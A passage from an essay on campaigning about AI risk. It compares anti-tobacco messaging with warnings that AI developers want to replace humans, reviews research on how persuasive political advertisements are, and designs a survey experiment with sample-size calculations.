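Campaigners against tobacco and oil companies had secrets to reveal, and people who read such revelations feel tricked. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decades of Deceit* (2025) links to decades of documents to show what fossil-fuel companies knew about climate change and when. *New Study Finds Tobacco Industry “Prevention” Ads Don't Work* (Corr, 2006) cites a federal judge's ruling that year that the tobacco companies had lied, and were still lying, about the dangers of their products and their marketing to children.

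Richard Sutton states his views on succession openly, so people can find them appalling without feeling deceived. Whatever part of the "truth" anti-smoking campaign's success came from exposing lies may therefore not carry over to AI. His openness also helps campaigners, because they need no leaked documents and he can't deny having said it. But AI companies can reply that he was giving a philosophical opinion about the long run rather than stating company policy, a defense that cigarette makers didn't have for selling cigarettes.

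The "truth" campaign accused companies of greed and deceit, and nobody thought they wanted smokers to die. Its accusation is closer to a corporate-power message, or to Jacob Coxon's charge that AI laboratories are gambling with people's lives, than to the claim that developers want to replace people. Even much stronger tobacco evidence would show only that naming a culprit can help, not whether it helps to say that the culprit *wants* the harm.

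According to *Anti-industry beliefs and attitudes mediate the effect of culturally tailored anti-smoking messages*, the tobacco campaigns draw on inoculation theory, the idea that people who hear the counterarguments first are less open to harmful persuasion later. If the replacement message works that way, its main effect would be to make people more resistant to the AI industry's promises about cancer cures. A simple experiment that tests the message before people hear those promises might therefore find no benefit.

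### How much advertisements differ

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, examined how much a campaign's choice of message matters. They analysed 146 experiments on 617 video advertisements, which American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people through a company called Swayable in 2018 and 2020. Each experiment randomly assigned people to watch a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement. The archive includes every eligible test, so unsuccessful advertisements weren't left out.

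The table shows the average effect on vote choice and the standard deviation of the true effects, which excludes differences that chance would produce between equally good advertisements. The last column gives the typical gap between two advertisements picked at random, assuming the true effects follow a bell curve.

| Elections | Average effect (points) | Standard deviation of true effects | Typical gap between two advertisements |
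|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The 2018 standard deviation is the corrected figure from the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The variation is about half the size of the average effect, so a good advertisement can easily be 50% more persuasive than an ordinary one. In absolute terms, however, the differences between advertisements are tiny, and they are even smaller outside a survey. For the 2020 races below presidential level, the researchers estimated that effects in the field were about a hundredth of those in the experiments.

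They also checked whether anger, name-calling, a negative tone and many other features predicted which advertisements worked best, but the answers changed from one set of elections to the next. The one consistent result was that pushier advertisements had larger effects on how favourably viewers saw the candidates, and this didn't hold for vote choice. The main features together explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice. Campaigns didn't add these features at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the advertisements' effects. Some of the researchers also work for Swayable, which profits if campaigns decide that they have to test everything. Still, a rule like "always say that someone wants it" would be an exception if it held up from year to year.

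Every advertisement in the archive supported a Democrat or attacked a Republican, and the researchers left out advertisements about issues. Opinions on AI may be easier to move than opinions on Donald Trump. Suppose a good warning about AI raises support for a law by six points, roughly the effect of the pessimistic speech about automation on its broadest question. If AI messages also vary by about half their average effect, two of them would typically differ by a little over three points. Because two messages usually differ in many ways besides the claim about intention, a test of that claim should, at the very least, be able to detect a difference as small as three points.

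### A direct test

The simplest informative experiment has five groups. Four read about AI, each with a different combination of two harms and two causes, and the fifth reads something unrelated.

| Harm | Someone wants it | Nobody needs to want it |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | A named developer hopes that AI will take over people's work | The same developer says that competition will bring this about anyway |
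| Human extinction | A named developer hopes that AI will take humanity's place | The same developer says that competition will bring this about anyway |

Both columns quote the same developer, so only the intention differs. The two versions should also be equally long and vivid, which researchers can check by having a separate group rate them first.

The quotations should be real, and both versions in the second row could quote Sutton. Half the participants could read only his prediction of succession, and the other half could read a version that replaces some of the detail with his approval of succession. Unless researchers find a developer who hopes for extinction itself, both versions should describe AI taking humanity's place, even though that makes the harm less stark. For jobs, Artisan's "Stop Hiring Humans" expresses the wish well enough, but researchers would have to look for a matching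 statement about competition from the same company. Several quotations per cell would be better than one, because a single odd sentence could decide the result.

The fifth group needs to read a text of the same length and answer its own comprehension questions, to avoid the uneven dropout that probably distorted the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. A random half of each AI group could also read a reply from the industry, to test whether the accusation's effect lasts after the reply or, as inoculation theory suggests, appears only then.

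Afterwards, researchers should ask about a demanding policy that about 60% of people support, so that support has room to rise or fall. They should also ask how much people trust the campaigners, the AI companies and the government, and whether violence against developers is ever acceptable. They should offer a real petition through a link that records which text each signer read, and repeat the questions some weeks later. Fang and Innocenti (2024), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, showed Americans videos that raised support for a carbon tax, but the increase faded after several months.

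The sample size follows from a rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference:

people per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

In the formula, p is the share of people who initially support the policy, and d is the difference to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2 is needed because both groups' averages are uncertain. With 60% support and a three-point difference, the formula gives 16 × 0.24 ÷ 0.0009, or about 4,270. The last column uses $2.50 per participant, the price Hewitt and colleagues took from campaign practitioners.

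| Difference to detect | People per group | Total for five groups | Cost of one survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,540 | 7,700 | $19,000 |
| 3 points | 4,270 | 21,350 | $53,000 |
| 2 points | 9,600 | 48,000 | $120,000 |

By comparison, the campaigns in Swayable's archive showed each advertisement to about 350 to 720 people on average. That is enough people to learn from hundreds of advertisements together, but too few to tell which of two similar ones is better.

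If the two versions about jobs came out exactly equal with 4,270 people per group, the margin of error would be about two points either way. Researchers could then rule out a large advantage for the replacement message, but not a one-point advantage. Pooling both harms would narrow the margin to about 1.5 points, provided that intention matters about equally for each.

Naming an intention may add more to some warnings than to others, and testing for that takes many more people. Suppose that saying someone wants the harm adds four points to a warning about jobs and one point to a warning about the species. The study would then have to detect the three-point gap between those gains. Each gain is a difference between two uncertain averages, so the gap contains the random error of four averages. That doubles the number of people needed in each group, to about 8,540, and there are four groups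 instead of two. The total is about 34,000 people, four times the 8,540 needed to compare two versions of a single warning. If the gap were 1.5 points, the total would quadruple again, to about 137,000.

Researchers can use a smaller sample if they also ask about the policy before people read anything. If the first answers correlate with the later ones at 0.7, for example, adjusting for them cuts the sample needed by about half. But people may be reluctant to change an opinion they gave a few minutes earlier, so it would be better to ask the first question a week in advance.

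Dropout also makes lasting effects harder to detect. If half the participants return for the follow-up, an experiment that could detect a three-point effect immediately after the message can detect only effects of about 4.2 points or more several weeks later, when the effect has probably shrunk. Researchers who care most about lasting effects should start with at least twice as many people. Even the experiment that compares the two harms, with a control group added, would need about 43,000 participants and cost about $107,000 before any follow-up. That is a little over 1% of the cost of the Future of Life Institute's advertisements, while Hewitt and colleagues calculate that a typical Senate campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on tests.
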